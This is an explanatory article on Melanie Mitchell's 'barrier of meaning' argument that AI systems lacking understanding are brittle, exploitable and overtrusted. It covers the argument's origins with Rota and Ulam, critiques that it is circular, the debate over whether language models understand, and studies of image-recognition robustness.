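# The "barrier of meaning" argument: Melanie Mitchell on why AI without understanding is brittle, exploitable and overtrusted

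## What is the "barrier of meaning" argument?

The "barrier of meaning" argument is a case against trusting artificial intelligence (AI) too far. The American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made it in a New York Times op-ed of 5 November 2018 and developed it in a book the following year. She argued that AI systems process words, images and sounds without understanding the situations these describe, so they fail in ways people do not expect, and attackers can deliberately make them fail. She thought the most pressing danger was that people would rely on such systems anyway. She ranked this above the danger of "superintelligence", a hypothetical intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field.

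The main text is about three pages long. Mitchell reprinted it as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019) in the journal *Information*, with a list of the studies she had relied on.

### Mitchell and the AI of 2018

Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems in New Mexico. She received her doctorate in computer science from the University of Michigan in 1990 under Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Together they developed Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, most people say that ijk should change to ijl. Applying the change to xyz is harder because z has no successor, so the solver has to rethink what would count as "the same" change. One of their papers on Copycat, from 1990, has "the emergence of understanding"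 in its title, so Mitchell did not come to the subject believing that machines could never understand. Her complaint in 2018 was about the machines that the field was actually building.

Those machines mostly used deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes a result to the next layer. The weights start out random. To train a network to classify images, engineers give it a labelled photograph, measure how far its answer is from the label, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with an enormous number of photographs. The engineers don't supply a definition of a dog, so the network comes to use whatever regularities in the training data (the collection of examples) reduce the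 error, and these may not be the ones a person would use.

The method worked very well. By 2018, as Mitchell herself notes, programs could recognise faces, transcribe speech, spot financial fraud, beat grandmasters at chess and Go, and translate between hundreds of languages. Large language models, networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to converse, reason or act, had not yet reached the public, and ChatGPT was released four years later. Within three days of the op-ed, a language-processing researcher responded on Andrew Gelman's blog in *Melanie Miller says, "As someone who has worked in A.I. for decades"* (2018). He thought the op-ed was spot-on about the hype. His example of a language task that computers did well was search, where computers are fast and people are not much good.

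Deep learning also had two known weaknesses, and the op-ed depends on both. Brittleness is a tendency to fail when inputs differ from the training data in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. For example, a network trained only on pictures of cows on grass may miss a cow on a beach. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a system err, using a change that is imperceptible or irrelevant to people. In an image, for example, an attacker who can compute how each pixel affects the network's answer can shift thousands of pixels by a tiny amount, each in the direction that pushes the network toward an error. No single shift is visible, but their combined effect changes the answer.

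### Where the phrase comes from

Gian-Carlo Rota, a mathematician and philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the phrase "barrier of meaning" in a 1986 essay in memory of his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos Laboratory. Rota reprinted the essay as *The barrier of meaning* (1997) in a collection of his writings. It recounts a conversation relevant to AI that the two men had on a walk in Santa Fe, and *The Unmeaning Machine* (Monti, 2023) quotes the central passage. Ulam asked Rota to imagine writing a dictionary of common words. When we try to make the definitions precise, we end up describing functions, or roles, instead of objects, and each role belongs to some context: "Take away the context, and the meaning also disappears."

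Rota had discussed this at greater length the year before, in a dialogue with the physicist David Sharp for the magazine *Los Alamos Science*. Rota and Sharp credit Ulam with the example of a key. You cannot identify a piece of metal as a key by staring at it or analysing its molecules unless you already have some grasp of what keys are for. Rota's other example is people coming out of an airport gate. A child can tell that they are arriving as well as walking, but a machine cannot, because nothing in the motion of their legs marks the difference. He also asks how one could tell birds flying from birds migrating.

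From such cases Rota concluded that what we perceive is "a function, not a thing", and that a machine that sees would need to be programmed with some sense of purpose. The barrier lies between registering physical data and understanding the role the data play in someone's world. Rota did not think the barrier was impassable. When the interviewer suggested that a machine with expectations would be hard to build, he answered that nobody had built one yet, but that it might be less mysterious than it sounded.

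Mitchell took over the phrase but applied it to a different kind of AI. In the mid-1980s, programmers wrote most of the rules of AI systems by hand, and those systems could hardly recognise anything. Rota's example of a hard challenge was getting a computer to tell when a man is wearing a uniform. Sharp even claimed that recognition is impossible without built-in expectation. Deep learning systems now recognise many things, though nobody programmed a sense of purpose into them. Rota and Sharp may have asked for too much, or the networks may recognise a key in a way that has little to do with knowing what keys are for, which is Mitchell's view. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) uses the phrase for the belief that people actually understand the situations they meet, while even the most advanced AI does not yet have a humanlike understanding of the concepts its makers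 are trying to teach it.

### The op-ed from start to finish

Mitchell begins with two forecasts. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, had said that within five to ten years his company would get AI past human level in vision, hearing, language and general cognition. Shane Legg, chief scientist of Google's DeepMind, had predicted human-level AI for the mid-2020s. (She calls Zuckerberg's statement recent, though her reference list dates it to November 2015. For Legg's, she cites a page on a wiki about the future.) She was certain that both would fall short because she had watched similar predictions fail for decades. The slides for her talk *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning* include some earlier examples. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected its new electronic computer to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1965 the economist and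 AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected the problem of AI to be substantially solved within a generation.

This is the least supported part of the op-ed. Earlier forecasters were wrong about other kinds of machine, which is a good reason for caution but not nearly enough to justify certainty.

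Mitchell then gives examples of errors from daily life. Her phone transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed" in a sentence about a man who needed a hat. Google Translate translated "pen" as *stylo*, the French word for a writing pen, in a sentence about a pig in an enclosure. A person who knows about pigs would not make that mistake, but the sentence itself does not contain the knowledge needed to avoid it. This illustrates Rota's point about context.

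In studies Mitchell cites, question-answering programs made errors after experimenters appended an irrelevant snippet to the document. Changes of lighting, image filters or a little noise defeated programs that recognise objects and faces. A small elephant pasted into a picture of a living room caused a vision program to misclassify other things in the room. Game-playing programs with "superhuman" skill failed once someone changed the background colour or moved the paddle. Mitchell concludes that the best AI programs can be unreliable when a situation differs even slightly from their training. Some of the resulting errors would be funny, but others would be serious. She asks the reader to imagine an airport system that mistakes a passenger for a criminal, or a self-driving car that, in odd light, fails to notice someone about to cross the street.

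Deliberate attacks worry her more. Researchers had shown that tiny changes to an image could fool object recognition, that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a car's vision system misread it, and that a recording could sound like background music to a person while giving a voice assistant a hidden command. She writes only that hackers could do these things "in principle", and she reports no actual crime.

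Mitchell argues that although these programs seem fluent, they do not understand their inputs or outputs in any humanlike way, which leaves them open to unexpected errors and undetectable attacks. They rely on shallow features, whereas people use common sense and the abilities to generalise, form abstract concepts and make analogies. Common sense here means broad intuitive knowledge of how the world works and of what other creatures, especially humans, want and are likely to do. Researchers had tried for decades to give machines both common sense and these abilities, with little progress.

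In one paragraph near the end, Mitchell warns that companies and governments are putting programs without common sense to work in the real world. The most dangerous thing about AI systems, she says, is that "we will trust them too much and give them too much autonomy" without being fully aware of their limits. She closes by recommending that the field step back from ever bigger networks and data collections and return to the interdisciplinary study of intelligence from which AI began. She thinks trustworthy AI will require this, although commercial pressure rewards systems that work "well enough" on narrow tasks.

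### The argument in numbered steps

Stripped of its examples, the op-ed comes to this:

1. Today's AI systems lack humanlike understanding of what they process and produce.
2. This lack makes them brittle, so that they fail unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and exploitable, so that attackers can make them fail on purpose.
3. People will trust these systems too much and give them too much autonomy, because they are not fully aware of the systems' limits.
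4. Therefore overtrust, and not superintelligence, is the most dangerous aspect of AI.

These claims differ in kind. Step 1 is a claim about machines, but it is also partly conceptual, since nobody can test for understanding without first deciding what would count as having it. Mitchell knew this when she wrote the op-ed. A month earlier, in October 2018, she had run a three-day workshop on the barrier of meaning at the Santa Fe Institute with the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song (Song also co-authored the stop-sign study). According to Mitchell, all thirty participants shared the intuition that AI lacks something like understanding. They also found the words "understanding" and "meaning" ill-defined, so they listed things that go along with understanding instead of defining it.

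Step 2 contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is the empirical claim that the systems fail. The op-ed supports this well, since nine of its twelve references are technical studies that bear on such failures. The second is the causal claim that the systems fail *because* they do not understand. A list of errors cannot establish this, because a network that was merely too small, or trained on too few examples, might make the same mistakes. The workshop's organisers had asked participants, as an open question, whether a lack of understanding makes AI systems susceptible to adversarial examples. In the op-ed a few weeks later, Mitchell answers yes without qualification. By 2020 she is more careful, writing that the lack of understanding "may underlie" the limits of current systems and that researchers are still debating whether more data or more layers would be enough.

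Step 3 is an empirical claim about people, and partly a forecast. The op-ed offers no evidence for it and cites no study of how much people trust AI or of what happens when they do. This is a real gap, because the argument's conclusion is about trust. The three remaining references are to the two forecasts and to a book by the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, from which Mitchell takes a quip about stupid computers that have already taken over the world.

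Mitchell concludes that overtrust is the *most* dangerous aspect of AI, but the other three steps show at most that it is dangerous. She also needs the premise that AI's other dangers are smaller or further off. For superintelligence, her certainty that human-level AI is not close seems to supply that premise, though she never connects the two. This makes the forecasts in her opening paragraphs more important to the argument than they appear. She does not compare overtrust with AI's remaining dangers, such as its use by governments for surveillance.

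The practical warning can also stand without the diagnosis. Giving control of a car to a system that fails unpredictably is equally risky whether the system lacks understanding or has seen too few examples. The remedy does depend on the diagnosis. If the networks fail because they lack understanding, and understanding does not come with size, then bigger networks and more data will not fix the problem, and Mitchell is right to send the field back to the study of cognition. If they only need more examples, engineers should continue with their current approach. A reader can therefore accept her advice about trust and reject her advice about research, or the reverse.

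### What the 2019 book adds

Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* came out in October 2019. The Santa Fe Institute's announcement, *New book* (2019), describes it as a history of the field, an explanation of how the systems work, and an account of their limits and of the errors people make in deploying them. The first of its five parts covers the history of AI and the basics of neural networks, and the next three cover vision, game-playing and language. The last part is called "The Barrier of Meaning".

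In the book she gives much more attention to how a network can get the right answer for the wrong reason. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, retells one of her stories, about a graduate student who seemed to have trained a network to tell photographs with an animal from photographs without one. When he looked more closely, he found that it was sorting them by whether the background was blurred. Nature photographers focus on the animal and leave the background blurred, so in his pictures the blur was nearly as good a sign as the animal itself. Researchers now use the term "shortcut learning" for getting right answers from features that happen to correlate with them in the training or test data. The story is a concrete example of what the op-ed vaguely calls "shallow features". It also shows why a good test score can mislead, since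 the shortcut also works on test photographs taken by the same kind of photographer.

The book's most important addition is its account of rare events, which Mitchell calls the "long tail" problem. According to TechTalks' *The AI book every thinking human should read* (2020), she argues that AI models generalise less well than people do, which leaves them vulnerable to the vast range of unexpected situations they could meet. A self-driving car deals with red lights all day, but it may go years without meeting a sofa in the fast lane, a flock of geese at a crossing or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each such event is very unlikely, but a great many are possible.

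Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, each of which happens on one trip in a million. Each kind is rare, but together they affect about one trip in a hundred. If a company records a million trips as training data, each kind will appear once on average. About 37 per cent of the kinds will not appear at all, and most of the others will appear only once or twice, which is very little for a method that learns from large numbers of examples. Ten million trips would include nearly all of them. But real roads also produce events that happen once in a hundred million trips, or once in a billion, and nobody has a list of them. Each increase in data therefore covers more kinds of event but still leaves some out.

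A human driver faces the same long tail and has far less driving to learn from. She has probably never seen a sofa on a motorway either, but she knows that sofas are heavy, that they don't move by themselves, and that another one may be about to fall off the lorry in front. The long tail is therefore a problem mainly for a system that cannot apply what it knows to new cases, which is how the book connects rare events to the lack of common sense. An engineer can reply that a network might learn enough general knowledge from its data to deal with a sofa it has never seen. This was still an open empirical question in 2019.

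The long tail also partly fills the op-ed's gap about trust. In the invented example, the car drives normally on ninety-nine trips out of a hundred. Its owner sees it work day after day but learns nothing about the hundredth trip. People would soon learn to watch a system that failed often and at random, but they have good reason to stop watching one that fails rarely, and in situations they have never seen it handle. That makes overtrust understandable, though this is still reasoning about how people would behave rather than a measurement of how they do.

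Mitchell discusses trust in the chapter on trustworthy and ethical AI, at the end of the part on vision. She weighs the good that AI already does and could do against its unpredictable errors, its biases, its vulnerability to attack and the difficulty of seeing how it reaches a decision. Her main example is face recognition, which can help to find a missing child but can also lead the police to the wrong person, with higher error rates for some groups than for others. She favours regulation and does not want to leave it to the companies alone. She is sceptical about proposals to program machines with moral rules, because a machine would need general common sense to tell which situation a rule applies to. The chapter broadens the op-ed's case considerably, because bias and opacity can do harm even when nobody has tampered with the input and nothing unusual has happened.

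The chapter on understanding, which opens the last part of the book, explains what the op-ed had only named. Mitchell describes the intuitive knowledge that people acquire very early about objects, living things and other minds. She suggests that we use this knowledge to build mental models of a situation and run them forward to imagine what will probably happen next and what would happen if we acted differently. Abstraction and analogy then let us apply an old model to a new situation. Mitchell had worked on both with Hofstadter thirty years earlier, and the next chapter returns to Copycat.

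## What does "understanding" mean here, and how could its absence be shown?

Mitchell's argument begins with the claim that AI systems lack humanlike understanding, and checking that claim requires knowing what she means by understanding. In the op-ed, she says that understanding in people rests on common sense about the world and other minds, and on the abilities to generalise, abstract and make analogies, but she doesn't define it.

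That list doesn't settle how much of each ingredient a system needs, or whether it could manage without one of them. For example, a sheepdog knows a great deal about how sheep behave but, as far as anyone can tell, makes few analogies, so we can't tell from the list whether it understands herding.

The word "humanlike" is also ambiguous. If Mitchell means that machines don't work the way people do, she is almost certainly right, but not much follows from that. A pocket calculator doesn't add the way a child does, yet it is more reliable. If she means that machines can't do what people can do, the claim bears directly on reliability, but someone has to test it one ability at a time, and a newer system may prove it wrong.

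### What the workshop listed instead of a definition

The participants in the 2018 Santa Fe workshop came from AI, robotics, psychology, animal behaviour, information theory and philosophy, among other fields. The organisers sent them five questions in advance:

- By what mechanisms do people and other natural systems extract meaning from experience, and could AI make use of them?
- How far do AI systems need to understand a situation to perform reliably in it, especially outside their training?
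- How far do they need to understand in order to explain their decisions?
- Does a lack of understanding leave them open to adversarial examples, and could engineers defend against these without supplying humanlike understanding?
- How do we determine whether a system actually understands?

The participants left the last question open. In her report of the meeting, Mitchell gives their list of "correlates", things that go along with understanding in people and other animals. These are the main ones:

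| Correlate | What the participants meant |
|---|---|
| Core knowledge | An innate or very early grasp of objects, events, causes and other minds |
| Abstraction | Learning general concepts from a few examples and carrying them over to new situations by analogy |
| Active perception | Seeking out information, and using what one finds to decide where to look next |
| Causal models | Representing what causes what in a situation, and using this to predict and act |
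| Metacognition | Modelling one's own thinking, which includes noticing that one needs to know more |
| Embodiment | Having a body that interacts with the world |

Some of these, such as embodiment, were controversial. Evidence that infants come to understand other people's goals only when they can reach for objects themselves suggests that embodiment matters. But robot vacuum cleaners have bodies and sense their surroundings, and nobody credits them with humanlike understanding.

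One participant proposed a practical test of whether a machine understands a single concept, such as jumping. The tester tells the machine to jump, then checks whether it can also point to someone else who is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, jump without hitting the ceiling, and jump gently when people are near. The test is appealing because a trick that works for one task probably won't work for the others. But a machine without legs would fail part of it even if it understood the concept.

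A correlate is also a weaker thing than a requirement. Feathers go along with flight in birds, but aeroplanes do without them.

Marvin Minsky had long objected to such terms, calling them "suitcase words" because people pack so many meanings into them. In 1980 he wrote that ideas like believing, knowing and meaning are useful in daily life but "technically too coarse to support powerful theories". Mitchell answers that ill-defined concepts, such as "gene" and "force", are often central to a science. That is fair, but it sets a standard for "understanding" to meet. Gregor Mendel did not know what his hereditary factors were made of, yet he could use them to predict the proportions of offspring in crosses he had not yet made. "Understanding" would meet the same standard if it let researchers predict failures they had not already seen.

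### The charge of circularity

In the op-ed, Mitchell takes the failures of deep learning as signs that the programs lack understanding, and she also says that this lack makes them prone to failure. In a later survey, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), Mitchell and her Santa Fe Institute colleague David Krakauer again call brittleness a key indicator of a lack of understanding. If failure is the only evidence that understanding is missing, then "it failed because it didn't understand" adds nothing to "it failed". Molière mocked this kind of explanation by having a doctor say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

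Mitchell's list makes this worse by including the ability to adapt concepts to new situations as part of understanding. A brittle system copes badly with new situations, so almost by definition it lacks some understanding. Step 1 then holds as long as the systems are brittle, but the causal claim in step 2 only restates step 1.

A doctor can infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection. This is not circular, because she can also test the patient's blood for bacteria, and that test doesn't depend on the fever. Mitchell's argument needs a similar test that shows whether a system understands without relying on the failures she wants to explain. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes its own framework for testing machines, points out that Mitchell and Krakauer offer neither a definition of understanding nor a method for evaluating it.

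### Looking for an independent test

For very simple programs, such a test exists. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This formula ignores air resistance, so in their example EQUATION gets only 76 per cent of the answers right while LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent, and anyone judging by the score will prefer LOOK-UP.

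Suppose the table covers only whole seconds. A person who reads the two programs can predict that LOOK-UP will have no answer for 3.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION will return about 60 metres. When LOOK-UP does fail, saying that it failed because it merely stores answers is informative. The explanation isn't circular, because we learned about the table by reading the program, not by watching it fail.

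Chen and colleagues use the example to separate two families of theory. On a "model-based" account, understanding consists of what a system has inside it, and good performance is only evidence of that. On an "ability-based" account, understanding consists of what the system can do, usually including in new cases. Mitchell's causal claim fits the model-based account much better, because if understanding is reliable performance across many situations, then unreliable performance is a lack of understanding rather than an effect of it.

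An ability-based test could still be useful if researchers fixed it in advance. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, began with how exams work for people. An examiner can ask a few questions about haiku and conclude that a student understands haiku, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. To make this precise, let f\*(x) be the correct verdict, valid or invalid, on each possible example x of a concept, and let f(x) be the verdict of the person or model under test. A "keystone" is a minimal set of examples such that any human being whose f matches f\* on the set matches it everywhere. A system has "potemkin understanding" if its f matches f\* on the keystone but not everywhere. (The name comes from the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.)

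"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven language models that could define a concept could also use it, across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that required them to produce an example, and 40 per cent of those that required them to edit one. The published rate for errors in judging whether something was an example is 0.55, but pure guessing scores 1 on that scale, so the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly said that they did not rhyme.

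Developers have long since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date. The study still gives a good reason not to interpret a model's exam results as we would a student's. It doesn't fully remove the circularity, though, because misapplying a concept is itself a failure. To remove it, somebody would have to show that models with high potemkin rates go on to fail more often at quite different tasks.

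The alternative is to read the network as we read LOOK-UP. This is much harder, because a network has no lines of code that state its method. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes from its internal activity. Chen and colleagues mention a network trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers were able to recover the state of the board from its internal activity. Another network, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but when researchers reconstructed the street map its predictions implied, the map contained impossible streets. This is the kind of evidence Mitchell needs, because it would lead us to expect, before any test, that the network would go wrong on an unfamiliar detour.

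Researchers who define understanding before examining AI systems don't always reach Mitchell's conclusion. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to what it models, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because they do little to unify what they have learned. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reviewed the interpretability research and found internal organisation that could support something like understanding. They also found that the models differ markedly from people because they run many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel.

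That difference causes trouble for any argument from failures. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, a later paper, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a language model to a jury that is replaced each morning by a new panel, which reads the notes on the table and adds its own. Some jurors have real expertise, others judge witnesses by their manner, and nobody presides. Some jurors may have understood the case even if the verdict is wrong, and perhaps none did even if it is right. A model may likewise give a wrong answer because it has no sound mechanism for the problem, because it has one that was not activated, or because cruder mechanisms overrode it. The error alone does not show which of these happened, yet they may need different remedies. A sound mechanism that is overridden might need only more training, whereas Mitchell wants the field to go back to the study of cognition.

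Queloz and Beckmann think we still need the concept of understanding, despite Minsky's complaint. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case. Even if the model scored 95 per cent on a test of diagnosis, she can't tell from that score whether to believe it about this patient, whose case is unusual. She needs to know whether its answer depends on how the disease's causes and symptoms are related or on some superficial cue. They argue that any vocabulary that draws this distinction brings back the concept of understanding under another name. This seems right, and it explains why Mitchell's claim about trust leads back to her claim about understanding.

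### The debate over language models

Until a few years ago, most AI researchers agreed with Mitchell that machines did not understand the data they processed. Large language models ended that agreement, according to Mitchell and Krakauer. Those who think the models understand language point to the quality of their text and to test scores that equal or beat people's. Their opponents reply that a model trained to predict words learns the form of language without its meaning. It can use the word "tickle", but it has no body and has never felt a tickle. They add that people are quick to see a mind in anything that talks, as users of the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. A 2022 survey asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 51 per cent said it could while 49 per cent said it could not.

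A high test score doesn't prove understanding, as an example from Mitchell and Krakauer shows. In one test of reasoning, the solver reads an argument and picks the statement that is consistent with it. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. The choices are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early language model, scored nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right choice. When they rewrote the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT did little better than chance.

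Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that much larger models may exploit correlations too subtle for anyone to notice, and so might score near-perfectly on any test without humanlike understanding. That could be true, but relying on it is dangerous, because if failures count against understanding and successes never count for it, no result could show that a machine understands. The researchers who studied BERT justified their conclusion by finding the shortcut, removing it and showing that the score fell.

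The survey leaves three possibilities open. First, talk of understanding may be a category error because such systems aren't the kind of thing that can understand. Second, the models may form something like human concepts even without physical experience, and form better ones as they grow. Third, they may have no such concepts but store so many correlations that they can do whatever understanding enables people to do, and perhaps more.

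Mitchell and Krakauer say that the models of the time lacked the compact causal concepts people use. But they are open to the idea that AI has created "new modes of understanding", citing DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They expect large statistical models to do best where a problem needs enormous recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is scarce and causes are clear. This differs considerably from the op-ed, where the lack of humanlike understanding was enough to explain unreliability. If there are several kinds of understanding, a system can lack ours and still be reliable on some problems, and researchers have to find out which problems those are.

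Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the best-known case that prediction can produce real understanding. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In 2023 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that doing this well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that led to the token. He accepts that the model learns statistics, but argues that to compress them it has to capture whatever in the world produces them, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who wrote the text.

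Shop receipts illustrate Sutskever's argument. A network could memorise some totals, but there are too many possible receipts to memorise them all, and the only dependable way to predict the total on a new one is to add up the prices. So a network that predicts totals almost perfectly must be doing something equivalent to addition, but one that predicts them only fairly well might be guessing a number of about the right size. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect training to push a network towards a model of the world, but it can't show how far any actual network has got. Sutskever has become more critical of the results. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell quotes his remark from autumn 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

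The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, had argued the opposite a year before the Patel interview. In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), they trace the problem to the training material, because language carries only a small part of what people know. It is bad at conveying how objects move or how to move when surfing a wave, and it works because readers already know the world it describes. Their example, "the box was in the pen", raises the same difficulty as Mitchell's pig. They grant that learning to predict text brings "some genuine understanding", but a shallow kind, like that of students who repeat their professors' jargon without knowing what it means. (Such students are also a reason to doubt the assumption by Mancoridis and colleagues that people who can define a concept can always use it.) Browning and LeCun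 conclude that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a language model could explain long division without being able to do it, and that it could remember only about a paragraph. In her Yale Review essay, Mitchell notes that AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The central claim is harder to assess, because developers now train models not only on text but also on images, people's ratings of answers, and programs and proofs that a computer can check.

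In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun has since defined the world model he thinks is missing as something that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. A system with a world model can plan, because it can predict the results of actions before taking any. He thinks a pure language model can't do this, and he no longer counts as "pure" those that generate many candidate answers and select the best. But he also thinks a system can learn the structure of the world through prediction, so long as it predicts in abstract terms and ignores details that nobody could predict. He and Sutskever therefore agree that prediction can lead to understanding, but differ over what a system must predict. Whichever of them is right, an argument about training can't show what a particular network has learned,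 so somebody has to test the network.

### Six principles and a horse

Mitchell's recent work is about how to do that. In a 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, she argued that researchers should study AI as psychologists study babies and animals, whose minds may also differ from an adult human's. Her write-up, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles, and she presented them again in August 2026 on a podcast, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). In brief:

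1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that appears to be smiling is terrified.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and run control experiments to rule out other explanations of the behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to see whether success survives.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Distinguish competence from performance, since a subject may have an ability and fail to show it for some unrelated reason.
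6. Analyse the errors, and welcome negative results.

She thinks the second is perhaps the most important and that AI researchers largely ignore it. Her main illustration is Clever Hans, a German horse who became famous in 1904 for doing arithmetic, telling the time and naming the composers of pieces of music. He answered by tapping a hoof. Observers at first suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could perform with the trainer away. An official study that year declared his abilities genuine.

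The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested whether Hans could calculate or was picking up hints from the person asking. If Hans could calculate, he should succeed even when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst had people ask questions they could not answer themselves, and Hans failed. Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner's face. By 1907 Pfungst had worked out that the horse was using slight changes in the questioner's expression to judge when to stop tapping. Questioners did not know they were making these changes, and even Pfungst could not stop Hans from reading his face when he tried.

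Sending the trainer away was also a control, but it could rule out only a trick by the trainer, because Hans could read other questioners' faces too. A control experiment excludes only the explanation it was designed to exclude, so the hard part is thinking of the right explanation to test. Pfungst's explanation also avoids circularity. He identified what Hans was doing instead of arithmetic, rather than attributing the failures to a lack of understanding, and this let him predict when Hans would succeed or fail. The researchers who found that BERT was relying on the word "not" did the same for a language model.

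Psychologists apply this standard to humans too, and some appealing results have failed it. In 2007 researchers reported that infants as young as six months preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, infants preferred the hindering puppet. The original team published a rebuttal in 2015, but a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference either way. The workshop's first correlate includes an early grasp of other minds, so the human side of Mitchell's comparison also depends on experiments that need checking.

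The fifth principle weakens the op-ed's argument. Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy under a cloth, and he concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists think the babies do know, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements. Mitchell's own group has seen something similar in AI models, which sometimes gave the correct rule for a visual puzzle but failed to apply it because they had misread the picture. In 2018 she inferred a lack of understanding directly from errors. By the standard she now recommends, she would first have to rule out that the programs had the ability but something else kept them from using it.

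## What did the failures Mitchell cited in 2018 show?

Most of the errors Mitchell cited as evidence that AI lacks understanding came from nine technical studies that other researchers released between 2013 and 2018. She gives each study a sentence or less, as an op-ed has to, so her readers could not tell which system the researchers had tested, how often it failed, or whether anybody used it outside a laboratory. Although the systems are long out of date, the studies show how much evidence she had when she wrote, and they differ from her account in several places.

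### Failures without an attacker

Photographs are often dark, blurred or grainy. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) measured how much this matters by damaging the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, in 15 ways. These included noise, blur, snow, fog, altered brightness and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The paper then tested networks trained only on undamaged pictures. The oldest was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, and the most accurate in the main comparison was ResNet-50.

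ResNet-50's first answer was wrong for 23.9 per cent of clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich report its errors on damaged photographs as a percentage of AlexNet's. Converted to ordinary error rates, these are about 32 per cent for altered brightness, 54 per cent for fog and 71 per cent for the most common kind of random noise. The average over all 15 kinds of damage is about 61 per cent.

AlexNet did worse throughout, but damage to the images raised its error rate by about as much as ResNet-50's. AlexNet's rose from 43.5 per cent to about 79 per cent, or 35 points, while ResNet-50's rose by 37. Networks had become much better at recognising objects, but Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed. They kept that finding in their revised version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019).

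Mitchell cites this work for the claim that programs that recognise "faces and objects" can fail dramatically under modest changes of lighting and filtering that don't affect people "in the slightest". The failures were dramatic, but the study included no faces, and brightness was the change that ResNet-50 handled best. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the changes as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing", so not all of them were modest. They also didn't test people, but relied on earlier work, including a study in which people coped with noise and blur better than networks did, even after the networks had trained on noisy or blurred pictures. That evidence supports the claim that people do better than networks, but not that people are unaffected.

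A second experiment in the same paper, which the op-ed leaves out, suits Mitchell's argument better. Hendrycks and Dietterich collected 10,000 icons in 50 classes, drawn in the styles of companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and trained three networks on every style except Microsoft's. The networks scored 97 to 98 per cent on new versions of icons in styles they had seen, but only 48.5 to 58.3 per cent on Microsoft's icons. Those icons weren't blurred or darkened, yet networks that had learned to recognise a football in several companies' drawings often couldn't recognise one in Microsoft's. This looks much more like a failure to form an abstract concept. Even so, a change in the training method raised one network's score from 51.8 to 76.0 per cent.

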